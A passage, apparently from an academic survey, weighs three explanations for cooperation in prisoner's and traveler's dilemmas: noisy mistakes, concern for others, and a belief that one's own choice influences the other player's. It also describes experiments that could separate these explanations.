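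Mistakes explain some results better than others. In the usual model of noisy choice, people choose an option more often the better it pays on average. Defecting always pays more in a prisoner's dilemma, so mistakes alone cannot raise cooperation above 50 percent. Charness and colleagues observed 60 percent in one of their games, and Capraro and Halpern report nearly 80 percent in an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost. Mistakes remain a good explanation of high claims in the traveler's dilemma when the penalty is small, because a player then loses little money by making one.

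Concern for others is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Capraro and Halpern concede that a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever gets least, predicts all the regularities they list. It is also often impossible to tell from the data which kind of concern motivates people. Shields (2022) notes that when cooperation pays both players equally, as in the experiment with four dilemmas, wanting to increase the total, wanting to help the worse-off player and disliking inequality all predict the same ranking of cooperation rates.

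Experiments could still tell a belief in dependent choices from these motives. Daley and Sadowski (2016), in *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”*, show that in prisoner's dilemmas a model of people who act as if their choice influenced the other's is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity. Shafir and Tversky's comparison of known and unknown choices uses one such difference, but it does not measure the belief itself. Capraro and Halpern call for experiments on whether people think others can see through them, and how large they take $\alpha$ to be. To test Fourny's description, an experimenter would also have to ask cooperators what they think the other player would have done if they themselves had defected. His description does not fit cooperators who answer that the other player would have cooperated anyway.
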